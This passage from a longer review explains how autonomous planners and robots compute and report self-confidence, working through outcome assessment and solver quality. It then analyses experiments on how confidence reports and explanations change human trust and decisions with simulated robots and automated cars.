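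Designers also choose whether to express probabilities in numbers or words. Wang and colleagues cite a survey which found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but use words when telling others. In a study of medical decisions, people did better with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", although they said they preferred words. The robot's templates use both numbers and words. In tests with people, Wang and colleagues added only the belief or observation sentences to the robot's decisions.

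### Five questions about a machine's competence

A teammate who reads "67% confident" still has to decide whether 67% is enough. Factorized machine self-confidence, a framework that Israelsen and colleagues developed, compares the machine's results with a standard that someone outside the machine has set. It grew out of the panel of indicators by Hutchins and colleagues, for which human experts entered the confidence levels by hand. The newer framework calculates them from the planner's own data. It has five factors, each of which answers a question:

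- Alignment with user intent: did the machine translate the user's wishes into the right task and rewards?
- Model and data validity: is the planner's model close enough to the real world?
- Solver quality: are the planner's approximations good enough for this problem?
- Outcome assessment: are the plan's likely results acceptable to the user?
- Historical performance: what do earlier runs, by this machine or similar ones, suggest?

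For the doughnut truck, different changes should affect different factors. Letting the planner explore more possible futures should raise solver quality. Requiring the truck to stop far from the customer should lower the outcome assessment, however well the planner works. If the truck did badly on the same roads last month, historical performance should fall.

Solver quality and outcome assessment are easy to confuse. In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) compare solver quality to an athlete's ability, and outcome assessment to the athlete's view of how the game will end. A very able athlete may know that the team is too far behind to win, and a poor, naive athlete's expectation of winning shouldn't be relied on. Solver quality and outcome assessment are the only two of the five factors with a fully developed calculation.

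### Outcome assessment

The obvious number to show a supervisor is the expected total reward, since the planner already maximises it. Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons not to. An average hides the spread of results, including the worst ones. The reward numbers are also partly arbitrary. Doubling all of them would double the expected total without changing a single turn the truck makes. Outcome assessment therefore compares the whole range of simulated results with an external standard:

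1. Simulate the plan many times and record each run's total reward, z, without discounting.
2. Choose a standard, z\*, which is the lowest total the user would accept.
3. Average the excess above z\* over all runs, counting runs below z\* as zero. This is the upper partial moment, or UPM.
4. Average the shortfall below z\* over all runs, counting runs above z\* as zero. This is the lower partial moment, or LPM.
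5. Combine the two into a score between −1 and 1:

I = (UPMᵏ − LPMᵏ) / (UPMᵏ + LPMᵏ)

The constant k sets how sharply the score changes when one moment outweighs the other. With k = 1, the formula is I = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM). The score is 1 if every run beats the standard, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the excess and the shortfall balance.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) applied the method to a simulated robot crossing a grid. The robot loses 1 point per move, gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for driving into a crater. They simulated each plan 100 times. Suppose the robot reaches the goal after 40 moves in 80 of those runs, scoring +60 each time, and drives into a crater after 10 moves in the other 20, scoring −110 each time.

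If z\* = 0, then UPM = 0.8 × 60 = 48 and LPM = 0.2 × 110 = 22, so I = 26/70, or about 0.37. If z\* = 50, then UPM = 0.8 × 10 = 8 and LPM = 0.2 × 160 = 32, so I = −24/40 = −0.6.

Conlon and colleagues turned the scores into words. Scores from −0.25 to 0.25 were "fair", scores above that and up to 0.75 were "good", and anything higher was "very good", with "bad" and "very bad" as the mirror image. A participant would then read a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." With z\* = 0, the standard they used throughout, the plan in the example is "good". With z\* = 50 it is "bad", although the plan hasn't changed. (The conversion formula printed in their paper lacks a minus sign and a logarithm. This is probably a misprint, since as it stands it can't produce both positive and negative scores.)

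Whether "bad" is fair depends on what the user wants. A standard of 0 means reaching the goal within 100 moves, and a standard of 50 means reaching it within 50. The successful runs take 40 moves, so 80% of runs meet either deadline. Raising the standard from 0 to 50 lowers the score because the successes beat it by 10 points instead of 60, and the failures miss it by 160 instead of 110. The lower score is useful to a user who values time to spare, but someone who only needs the robot to arrive by the deadline would be wrong to cancel because of it.

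Israelsen and colleagues also describe a version that ignores the margins and uses only the odds of meeting the standard, known in finance as the Omega ratio. Here the odds are 80 to 20, so the same formula gives 0.6 for both standards. They consider this version well suited to tasks that simply succeed or fail. They normally use the margins because they also want to show by how much a plan is likely to beat or miss the standard.

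The main score is based on UPM − LPM, which always equals the average total minus the standard, z\*. The average in the example is 26, so the score is positive for any standard below 26, negative for any standard above it, and 0, or "fair", at exactly 26. Conlon and colleagues described "fair" as meaning that the robot was equally likely to exceed or fall short of the user's expectations. That description fits the Omega version of the score but not the version they calculated, since 80 of the 100 runs in the example exceed a standard of 26.

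The label also depends somewhat on luck. If the true chance of success is 80%, a batch of 100 simulations will contain 75 or fewer successes about one time in eight. With z\* = 0, that is enough to change "good" to "fair". Running more simulations would fix this, and they run quickly in a simple grid, though not always on a slow onboard computer.

The formula is also a compromise. Israelsen and colleagues considered Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, which holds that people judge risky outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and give too much weight to extreme outcomes. The theory's parameters differ from person to person and are hard to estimate, so the researchers chose a simpler ratio from portfolio analysis. The ratio keeps the reference point, but with the settings above it counts a point lost the same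 as a point gained, so a supervisor who hates losing trucks may find "good" too generous.

On the truck's road networks, the score works as intended. On one network, Israelsen and colleagues simulated the best possible plan 10,000 times with z\* = 0. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached the customer, and the score was negative even though no better plan existed. Among three other networks they compared, the score was lowest where the truck couldn't get past the gang, higher where it had few routes to the customer, and highest where it had several ways to escape.

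### Solver quality

Those results all used the best possible plan, which a truck on a large network rarely has time to find. Solver quality estimates how much the truck loses by using an approximate planner. It compares the "candidate" planner on board with a "trusted" one, which is usually slower and uses more computing power. The trusted planner can be imperfect, as long as it is a good enough reference.

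Different planners store their plans in different ways, and some cover only part of the map, so comparing plans state by state is not practical. Israelsen and colleagues instead compare the total rewards that the two planners earn in simulation. The truck can't run the trusted planner, or it would use it for the delivery. They therefore run the trusted planner in advance on many training problems and teach a second model, called a surrogate, to predict its results from features of the problem, such as the number of intersections. On the night of the delivery, the truck simulates its own plan and compares the results with the surrogate's prediction. The idea comes from research on predicting how long an algorithm will take to solve a problem it hasn't seen.

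The comparison uses the Hellinger distance, H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, it simplifies to

H² = 1 − exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 8σ²)

If the trusted planner averages 500 points and the candidate 300, both with a standard deviation of 200, H is about 0.34. If the candidate averages −100 instead, H is about 0.82.

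The calculation adds a plus sign to the distance if the candidate has the higher average and a minus sign if it has the lower, because the distance alone doesn't show which planner is better. It then shrinks the distance if the gap between the averages is small compared with the range of rewards on other problems. For example, if two planners reliably earn 1 point and 2 points, their results barely overlap, but the difference is trivial if rewards on other problems range from −1000 to 1000. Finally, the calculation converts the result to a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means that the candidate is as good as the trusted planner. Bell curves are a rough fit for the truck, because its results fall into two clusters, one for deliveries and one for robberies. Israelsen and colleagues admit that assuming bell curves is sometimes questionable.

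Tests of the measure varied how many steps ahead the planner searched. On a network of 13 intersections, the trusted planner looked 9 steps ahead. Candidates that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead scored about the same, while those that looked only 1 to 3 steps ahead scored much worse. On a network of 45 intersections, where the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, only the candidates that looked 22 and 28 steps ahead came close to its score. Those that looked 7 and 10 steps ahead did very badly, although similar depths had been enough on the small network. A supervisor who had watched the truck succeed in a village could not have known this before sending it into a town.

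Surprisingly, on the large network, a planner that searched just one step ahead scored 0.83, better than the planners that searched 4 to 19 steps ahead. The deeper planners probably detected the danger but found no way around it, so they delayed and lost points. If so, their lower scores were accurate. More computing time doesn't always produce a better plan, and a display that showed only search depth would have misled the supervisor.

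Israelsen and colleagues also tested the surrogate, which they trained on 341 randomly generated road networks. With a trusted planner that looked 8 steps ahead, they varied the chance that the truck would move in the intended direction. At 75%, a candidate planner that looked 3 steps ahead was slightly worse than the trusted planner. At 25% it was slightly better, presumably because planning far ahead helps little when most moves go wrong. These tests show that the measure ranks planners sensibly in simulation. Later experiments examined whether the measure helps people, a question the 2018 paper left open.

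Supervisors need both scores because a low outcome assessment can have different causes. In one demonstration, Israelsen and colleagues used the easiest of the road networks but stopped the planner before it had finished. Every simulated run fell below the standard, which gave an outcome assessment of −1, the lowest possible score. A network with no way past the gang would produce the same score. The supervisor needs the solver quality score to tell whether to cancel the delivery or give the computer more time.

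### What the scores leave out

The most serious weakness is that the same model produces both the plan and the forecast of how it will do, so an outdated assumption about the gang's speed can give a bad route a "good" score. Solver quality doesn't help, because the trusted planner uses the same model. Israelsen and colleagues compare the danger to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes.

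Comparing forecasts with real results can expose the problem. Israelsen and colleagues recommend measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose the truck forecasts an 80% chance of arrival for each of 100 deliveries. If 80 arrive, the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If only 50 arrive, it rises to 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. But the supervisor needs a record of real deliveries to calculate the score, and by then the gang has taken many of them. A faster check is to compare events during a delivery with the model's predictions and recalculate the outcome assessment when those events look too unlikely.

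A single score also hides how likely and how large a plan's gains and losses are. Suppose z\* = 0 for two plans. One gains 20 points in 95% of runs and loses 190 in the rest. The other loses 20 points in 90% of runs and gains 360 in the rest. UPM is twice LPM for each plan, so both score 0.33 and are called "good". The first plan nearly always works but occasionally ends in disaster, while the second usually fails, though not badly. A hospital waiting for medicine would choose differently between them than a gambler would.

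The top of the scale has a similar problem. A plan that always beats the standard by a single point scores 1, or "very good", even though Conlon and colleagues defined "very good" as greatly exceeding the user's expectations.

McGinley and Ahmed, in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, propose an interface that would restore some of this information. Their prototype, for a rover on the Moon, lets the user expand the score to see the full distribution of simulated rewards, with several possible standards marked on it. The user can see how the reported confidence changes with the standard, and match parts of the distribution to routes on the map. This would reveal the difference between the two "good" plans above, but it would take longer to read, which matters if the score was meant to save the supervisor time.

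The other three factors are harder to compute because they concern choices people made before the planner started:

- Model validity is the closest to being practical. With records of past deliveries, a statistical test can show whether the model's transition probabilities fit what happened. On its first delivery in a new town, however, the truck has no such records.
- Alignment has two parts. Methods exist for checking whether the rewards match the user's preferences, but Israelsen and colleagues knew of none for checking whether the model covers everything the user cares about. If a customer wants the doughnuts undamaged and the model contains no potholes, no choice of rewards will make the truck avoid them.
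- Historical performance should capture knowledge that the model lacks. For example, high fuel prices may lead the gang to stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush, and another company's drivers may already know this. Turning such knowledge into a score is still an open problem.

It is also unclear how to combine the five factors. Israelsen and colleagues suggest either listing them separately or reporting the lowest. Reporting the lowest is cautious, since one serious weakness can ruin a delivery, but the display should also name which factor it is.

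### Policies with no model to simulate

Both calculations require simulated runs, so they suit planners that come with a model. Many newer robots learn a policy directly from examples and have no model to forecast results with. For these cases, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, trained a separate neural network on recorded runs to predict what would happen next. They then ran the policy many times inside this learned model to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes. The method extends outcome assessment to learned policies, but its forecasts depend on how accurately the network models the world.

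More recent work takes the confidence from the policy itself. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Some of these models assign a probability to the value they choose for each part of a movement, such as the rotation of the wrist. Zollo and Zemel average these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three parts of a movement give a confidence of 0.8. They normally calculate this confidence before the robot first moves, when a person can still stop it.

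A confidence of 0.8 describes how strongly the model favours its next movement, but the user wants to know whether the cup will end up on the shelf. Zollo and Zemel tested two ways to correct the confidence without changing how the robot moves, using four models in simulation. One rewords the instruction several times ("pick up the coffee cup", "grab the mug") and averages the resulting confidences, which consistently reduced the calibration error. The other uses a set of past attempts to adjust the confidence for each part of the movement separately, because the models are systematically overconfident about some parts and underconfident about others.

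*CalVLA* (2026) goes further and retrains the policy, because a robot trained to imitate demonstrations never learns whether its own attempts will succeed. The training compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through, and pushes confidence higher in the successful ones. Since changing the policy could make the robot worse at its tasks, the researchers also measure whether it still performs them as well. *VLAConf* (2026) avoids that risk by leaving the policy unchanged and estimating the chance of success from its internal features. This also works for models that don't assign probabilities to separate movements.

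*CalVLA* is designed to tell failures from successes, which is more useful than calibration alone for deciding which attempts to stop. Unlike outcome assessment, however, these newer methods have no z\* for the user to change. They estimate the probability of success as the researchers defined it, so a supervisor with a tighter deadline than the researchers had in mind would need a new definition of success and new training data.

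Agents built on language models can state their confidence in words or numbers without extra components. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent writes a number from 0 to 100 alongside each action, which should match the probability that the whole task will succeed. The paper uses this target instead of the correctness of each step because a long task usually has many valid solutions, so it is often unclear whether a particular step is right. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) examines agents that judge several aspects of their own performance during a task. It scores the accuracy of those judgements separately from the calibration of the agents' confidence in them.

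A numerical estimate from an AI agent may not be useful. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents analysed the same data many times. A supervising agent then read each analysis and its code and gave a number for how likely other runs were to produce a higher answer. When the data contained a real pattern, the correlation between these numbers and the true proportions was only 0.34. It fell to 0.18 when the data contained no pattern, which is when an analyst most needs a warning. Most of the numbers lay between 30 and 70, which suggests that the agent was hedging.

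## Experiments with simulated robots that report confidence or observations

Wang and colleagues tested their scouting robot's sentences on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant received $10 for a session of about 90 minutes. Participants completed three missions with the same robot and filled in a questionnaire after each. Wang and colleagues analysed data from 140 participants after excluding 20 who skipped questions or left early.

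The robot came in six versions, three of which were always right. The other three had the faulty camera that misses gunmen, so 16.7% of their advice was wrong. In each group of three, one robot gave only its verdict ("I think the place is safe"), one added a confidence figure, and one added what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had picked up. Participants learned whether the robot was right as soon as they entered the building.

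| Robot and message | Trust in ability (1–7) | Felt understanding (1–7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, verdict only | 4.31 | 3.66 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty, with confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty, with observations | 6.07 | 5.71 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Perfect, verdict only | 6.39 | 5.82 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
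| Perfect, with confidence | 6.18 | 5.53 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Perfect, with observations | 6.57 | 6.27 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of added information significantly improved every measure in the table except the share of advice people followed. With the perfect robot, neither made a significant difference to any measure. Each group had only 18 to 31 people.

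Someone who always obeyed the faulty robot would have been right 83.3% of the time. People who saw only its verdicts were right less often than that, so their own judgement made the team less accurate, while those who also saw its confidence were right more often.

### Which advice people followed

The share of advice followed lumps good advice together with bad. Wang and colleagues did not report the two separately, but it is possible to infer them from the averages. Let r be the share of right advice that people followed, and w the share of wrong advice. Since five-sixths of the faulty robot's advice was right,

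(5/6)r + (1/6)w = share of advice followed

(5/6)r + (1/6)(1 − w) = share of correct decisions

The second equation has 1 − w because rejecting wrong advice is a correct decision. For the verdict-only group, the right-hand sides are 0.742 and 0.719. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (1/6)(2w − 1) = 0.023, so w is about 0.57 and r is about 0.78.

| Message from the faulty robot | Right advice followed (inferred) | Wrong advice followed (inferred) |
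|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 78% | 57% |
| With confidence | 96% | 28% |
| With observations | 91% | 34% |

On this reading, the confidence figures made people more willing to follow good advice and much more willing to reject bad advice. These effects partly cancel out in the overall share of advice followed, which is why that share changed so little.

The equations behind this inference assume that a correct decision means wearing the gear in dangerous buildings and leaving it off in safe ones. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a companion paper on the same experiment, gives that definition. The perfect robot's results also fit it, since the share of advice followed equals the share of correct decisions in all three groups. If wearing gear needlessly had counted as correct, the share of correct decisions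 would have been higher.

The equations also assume that both groups received wrong advice equally often. This may not be exactly true, because people who entered a dangerous building without gear had to search the town again and may have remembered where the danger was. But the pattern holds if the share of wrong advice was anywhere from 12.5% to 20%, with the verdict-only group following 56–59% of it and the confidence group 21–32%. Even if the difference in overall compliance was due to chance, the rise in correct decisions still has to come from people telling good advice from bad more successfully.

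### Whether the faulty robot deserved the trust

Without added information, people rated their trust in the perfect robot about two points higher than their trust in the robot with a broken camera. When the robots reported confidence figures, the gap shrank to 0.03 points.

Wang and colleagues reasonably suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the added information made it more useful. A robot that is usually less confident when it is wrong may be nearly as useful as one that is never wrong, if its teammate reads every message. But participants were rating the robot's ability, which the messages did not change. A commander who used these ratings to choose a robot for a job where nobody would read the messages might well choose the faulty one.

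The ratings of understanding are harder to justify. People who saw statements such as "I am 78% confident" felt that they understood the robot's decision-making much better, even though such statements don't explain how the robot reached its verdict. Wang and colleagues call this concerning because these people would not know that the camera needed repair. People also felt they understood the perfect robot when it gave only verdicts, so they may have been rating how well things went.

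The companion paper also tested a message that reported the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone. With the faulty robot, trust (4.28) and correct decisions (74.0%) were about the same as with the verdict alone. When a camera that may be broken reports no gunmen, the participant still doesn't know whether to put on the gear. A report that the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation is enough to decide. A longer message was therefore not enough to raise trust, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the message has to help people decide.

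The companion paper's 202 participants appear to include the original 140, since the averages match, so it is not a replication of the main result. It also shows that participants were recruited in two rounds, the first for the verdict alone and the two-sensor message, and the second for the confidence figures and the three-sensor message. Every group that did well with the faulty robot came from the second round, so differences between the rounds could explain some of the improvement.

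Trust in the perfect robot hardly differed between the verdict-only group and the second-round groups, which is some evidence against this. But the verdict-only group completed only 77.4% of missions with that robot, compared with more than 90% in the second round. The difference was not significant, but the messages probably don't explain it, because the robot had no mistakes for them to reveal. All the incomplete entries also came from groups that received explanations. If the people who dropped out were the ones the messages confused, the averages for those groups are too favourable.

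### The follow-up with military students

In *Is It My looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues avoided the problem of separate rounds by having each participant work with every version of the robot. The participants were 61 students at a US military school, who received course credit. Each completed eight missions of 15 buildings, and the robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission. An injury used up three of the ten minutes allowed.

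| Measure | Verdict only | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Advice followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Named the faulty component | 41.4% | 27.5% |

All of these differences were significant. Stated trust rose by two points while the students followed less of the robot's advice, so neither measure is a good substitute for the other. *Humans vs. Robots*, a more recent study of people who watched an agent point at things, also found no relation between trust scores and how much people used the pointing.

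In the first experiment, the confidence figures went with more compliance, and here they went with less. Decisions improved both times. The same two equations, with one-fifth of the advice wrong, suggest why. With verdicts alone, the students followed about 86% of the right advice and practically all of the wrong advice. With confidence figures, they followed about 90% and 35%. (The figure for wrong advice with verdicts alone comes out at 101%, which is impossible, so the assumptions can't hold exactly.)

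Students obeyed the robot even though they rated it at 2.99 out of 7. Wang and colleagues think the low ratings came from following it too often and getting hurt. The time limit may have left students little choice but to obey. The gear took 20 seconds to put on and 20 to take off, so wearing it in all 15 buildings would have used up all ten minutes.

The last row of the table confirms the earlier worry about felt understanding. When the robot gave confidence figures, the students felt they understood it better, but they were worse at naming the part that needed repair after each mission. Wang and colleagues suggest that students without the figures had to work out for themselves what was wrong with the robot, while those with the figures just used them. This would matter a great deal to whoever maintains the robot, though it hardly matters to a teammate who only has to get through the building.

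After each mistake in the follow-up, some versions of the robot admitted the error and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This had no significant effect overall. It may have raised trust slightly when the robot gave only verdicts (from 2.86 to 3.13), but it made no difference when the robot also gave its confidence. The students never saw a robot improve, so they had little reason to value the promise. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that research on repairing trust has produced mixed results, and suggests that teams may do better to aim for "good enough" trust than for a full recovery.

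### Confidence reported before a drive

The scouting robot's messages each covered one building, while Conlon and colleagues tested a report that covered a whole task. Their 155 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, had to get a robot across a mostly dark grid to a goal. They could drive it themselves, leave it on automatic, switch between the two at any time, or abort. Craters ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was on automatic.

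Before some of the tasks, the robot reported its outcome assessment in words, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. Some participants received informed reports, which came from simulations of the plan, while others received random ones. Every participant also did a set of tasks with no report. Separately, some participants had a robot that followed its plan, and others had one that moved at random half of the time. Participants did not know which kind of robot or report they had.

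Participants started each task with five bonus points, which affected their pay. They lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they aborted, and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. Aborting was therefore better than leaving the robot on automatic only if the robot's chance of success was below 40%.

Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues report an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, but their test statistic implies about 0.15. Participants also aborted more missions when they saw a report, possibly because it indicated how difficult the task was. Some of the drop in failures may therefore come from these aborted missions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of them would have succeeded, which the analysis does not address.

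Informed reports did not significantly raise stated trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25). The tests were one-tailed, meaning they checked for a change in only one direction. The analysis also seems to have counted each questionnaire several times, because the tests were based on far more ratings than 155 people answering twice each could have given. Both choices make a significant result more likely, so the lack of one is more convincing.

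How the robot drove had a much larger effect. Participants whose robot followed its plan rated its reliability 1.0 standard deviations higher, and its capability 1.13 higher, than participants whose robot drove erratically. Reports could still be useful for trust. Conlon and colleagues point out that participants may have thought the questionnaire was only about driving, and ignored how well the robot judged its own chances.

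The reports clearly changed what people did. Conlon and colleagues measured this with the control proportion:

(robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

A trip's score is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the participant does, so a trip with 30 robot moves and 10 human ones scores 0.5. Participants took significantly more control after "bad" and "very bad" confidence reports than after "good" and "very good" ones, though they sometimes used automatic driving even after "very bad" reports.

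Participants also tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. A random "very bad" led people to take over from a robot that might have managed well, and a random "very good" led them to leave it alone when they should have taken over. Each participant saw reports on only about four tasks, so they had little chance to discover that a robot's reports were uninformative.

Any message about confidence might make people more careful, even if it contains no information. Comparing informed reports with random ones would separate the value of the information from the effect of seeing a message at all. Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their tests of failures and trust, so some of the benefit may have come from added caution.

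The informed reports were also flawed. As the paper describes the method, the simulations always used the robot's intended plan, but the erratic robot ignored that plan half of the time, so its informed reports must often have been too optimistic. They probably seemed less helpful than accurate reports would have.

### Explaining a departure from the plan

A robot that leaves its planned route for a good reason may still look broken. Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023) point out in *Explanations and trust* that most research on repairing trust concerns apologies, which may not suit this situation because an unexpected action is not necessarily an error. An explanation seems more appropriate.

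*Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 60 people from a US university and its surroundings. A robot searched a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. The participant watched its video feed, marked victims and structural changes on a map, and exchanged text messages with the robot. A trained researcher actually controlled the robot and answered from a script. In each of two 20-minute missions, the robot left the planned route when it met one of four blocked passages or found one of four new openings.

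One group's robot explained every departure without being asked, while a second group's explained only on request. A third group had the same robot as the second, but first practised asking it questions in a training session. The last group's robot answered requests for an explanation with "sorry, I am unable to help you with that."

Trust did not differ between the groups, and neither did the share of victims they recorded correctly. The accuracy of their maps did not differ significantly overall, but in one comparison between two groups, people who received unprompted explanations drew more accurate maps than people trained to ask. Chiou and colleagues recommend that robots both volunteer information and answer questions, but because the groups differed so little, the support for this comes largely from regressions that explain 15% to 21% of the variation in results.

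Chiou and colleagues offer several reasons why they found no effect on trust. Participants could usually see the blocked passage on the video, so the explanation gave them little new information. The robot and the participant had the same goal. The work was also demanding, which left little time to think about the robot. Another possibility is that trust was already near its limit. Chiou and colleagues call the average score of 2.83 moderate, but under the paper's scoring rule, scores range from 2, the most trusting, to 34. If that rule is right, trust had almost no room to rise.

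This result is compatible with the scouting experiment, despite the apparent conflict. Like the perfect scout, whose messages had no significant effect, the Minecraft robot made no mistakes. Minecraft participants also had no advice to accept or reject, so even a very informative explanation could not have helped them catch an error.

### More recent tests of machine confidence

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, came closer to the comparison missing from the 2022 experiment by testing two sources of confidence for the same task, with messages to participants in both cases. Participants worked with two image classifiers that were each right about 80% of the time. One took its confidence from the probability it assigned to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used a separate network trained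 to predict whether the label was correct. Each classifier asked for help when it seemed to need it, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in.

People trusted the classifier with the better confidence estimates about 34% more in the first round of the experiment. Across the study, Warmsley and colleagues report gains of about 40% in trust and 5% in team performance. The two classifiers were equally accurate, so people were responding to the better confidence estimates. They had good reason to value these estimates, because the team scored nothing on an image if the human took over needlessly or let an error through.

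The evidence is limited, however. Each round had only eight participants, recruited at the company that built the system, and sorting photographs is very different from sending a robot into a building. Warmsley and colleagues modelled their study on an earlier one in which displaying a classifier's confidence did not raise trust. They suspect this was because the confidence figures were poor.

Newer robots give some cause for concern if the quality of their confidence figures is what matters. The faulty scout was useful because its confidence tended to drop when its camera missed something. *EmbodiedMonitor*, a benchmark from November 2026, tested whether eight widely used AI models can do something similar during simulated household tasks. The models were often overconfident. They reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice when earlier work had been undone. These errors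 also raised their confidence in the final result without good reason.

Their forecasts of the final result became more accurate as a task went on, but they overestimated their current progress more in the later stages. Their confidence was still somewhat useful for telling right judgements from wrong ones, so it might help a person decide what to check. The benchmark involved no human supervisors, but participants in the 2022 experiment followed even random reports, so people would probably follow these too.

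### What the simulations can and cannot show

A simulation lets researchers change a robot's messages while keeping everything else the same. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, for example, a rescue robot searched rooms and carried victims by the same rules in all four communication conditions, so its behaviour could not explain differences between the groups. Simulations also record the true state of every building or crater, so researchers can tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one, which would be very difficult in a real disaster. These experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that a message can change people's decisions, and that it helps when it separates the robot's good advice from its bad advice.

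These experiments are much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be elsewhere. Participants had little to lose, since death in the scouting game meant restarting the town and a crater meant losing a few bonus points. Some of their ratings may therefore reflect confidence more than trust. Few participants had relevant experience, either. Of the 140 people in the first scouting experiment, one was on active military service and four had worked with a robot or other automated squad member.

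People who do such work may have stricter standards. *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* reports interviews about robots for mine rescue. One interviewee wanted to see the trials and check that the robot "was actually accurate." Another would not accept a system that failed even 1% of the time. The online participants gave 6.15 out of 7 to a scout that was wrong about one building in six. The interviews may exaggerate this difference, since a rescuer who rejects all electronics in an interview might still use a robot when the alternative is to enter without information. But several robots have failed in real mine disasters, and displaying a confidence figure may do little to change the minds of people who know about those failures.

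The scouting experiments also made it unusually easy to learn when to believe the robot. Participants found out within moments whether each verdict was right, so they could have worked out a rule such as ignoring any verdict with less than 75% confidence. The supervisor of the doughnut truck can't learn this way from a cancelled delivery, because nobody finds out whether the truck would have arrived.

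## Studies of vehicles that show what they see and plan

Passengers in a self-driving car can check part of what it displays by looking out of the window. If the windscreen outlines five pedestrians and six are waiting at the crossing, they can see that one is missing. The supervisor of the doughnut truck cannot check its display this way. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Woide and colleagues that explanations have to be verifiable to build trust.

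### Three outputs a car can display

Self-driving software combines data from cameras, radar, laser scanners, maps and satellite positioning into a model of the car's surroundings. It then works in three stages, and a designer can display the result of each:

- Detection identifies the objects around the car. A display might colour every cyclist red. This mainly informs competence, because it shows what the car's perception picks up and what it misses. If the colours start to flicker in heavy rain, it also informs situational normality.
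- Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. A symbol above a pedestrian might mean "about to cross". This also informs competence, and a street full of "unsure" symbols suggests that the car is somewhere it can't read well.
- Manoeuvre planning chooses the car's own path, which a display might draw as arrows on the road ahead. This should mainly inform predictability.

Each stage depends on the one before, so if the car fails to detect a cyclist, it can't predict where the cyclist will go or plan around them. But an arrow pointing straight ahead looks the same whether the car has detected a cyclist at the kerb or missed them, so the planned path alone is a poor guide to the car's competence.

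### Comparing the three displays

In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) showed 216 people in the US a video of a drive through the busy centre of Ulm, Germany, and asked them to imagine sitting in an automated car. Most participants were young women, recruited online. Each person watched one of eight versions, with detection, prediction and the planned path each shown or hidden, and then filled in questionnaires.

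Working software produced some of the displays. One neural network coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, other vehicles blue and signposts yellow. Another judged whether each pedestrian meant to cross, and a circle above the person's head was dark blue for crossing, light blue for staying put and yellow for unclear. Both networks made visible mistakes. The researchers drew the arrows for the paths of the car and other vehicles by hand in a video editor, because they had no software that could work out these paths from the footage.

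| Measure | Display | Off | On |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | Planned path | 3.54 | 3.11 |
| Mental load (1–20) | Predictions | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Car recognises all pedestrians (1–7) | Predictions | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Car recognises all vehicles (1–7) | Predictions | 5.73 | 5.02 |
| Quality of steering (1–7) | Predictions | 5.99 | 5.64 |
| Too many visualizations (1–7) | Predictions | 2.53 | 4.16 |

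All of these differences were significant. Showing the planned path lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation. It did not significantly change how understandable or predictable people found the car, although predictability is the component it ought to improve. None of the displays significantly changed overall situation awareness, and almost no combination did significantly better than the plain video on any measure.

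Showing the path may have helped when people could also see the detected objects. With the path visible, people reported understanding the situation better if detection was also on, but detection made no difference when the path was hidden. Adding the path also raised ratings of how clear the reasons for the car's behaviour were when detection was on, and lowered them when it was off. This makes sense because an arrow can show that the car is about to swerve, but people need to see the pedestrian highlighted in red to know why.

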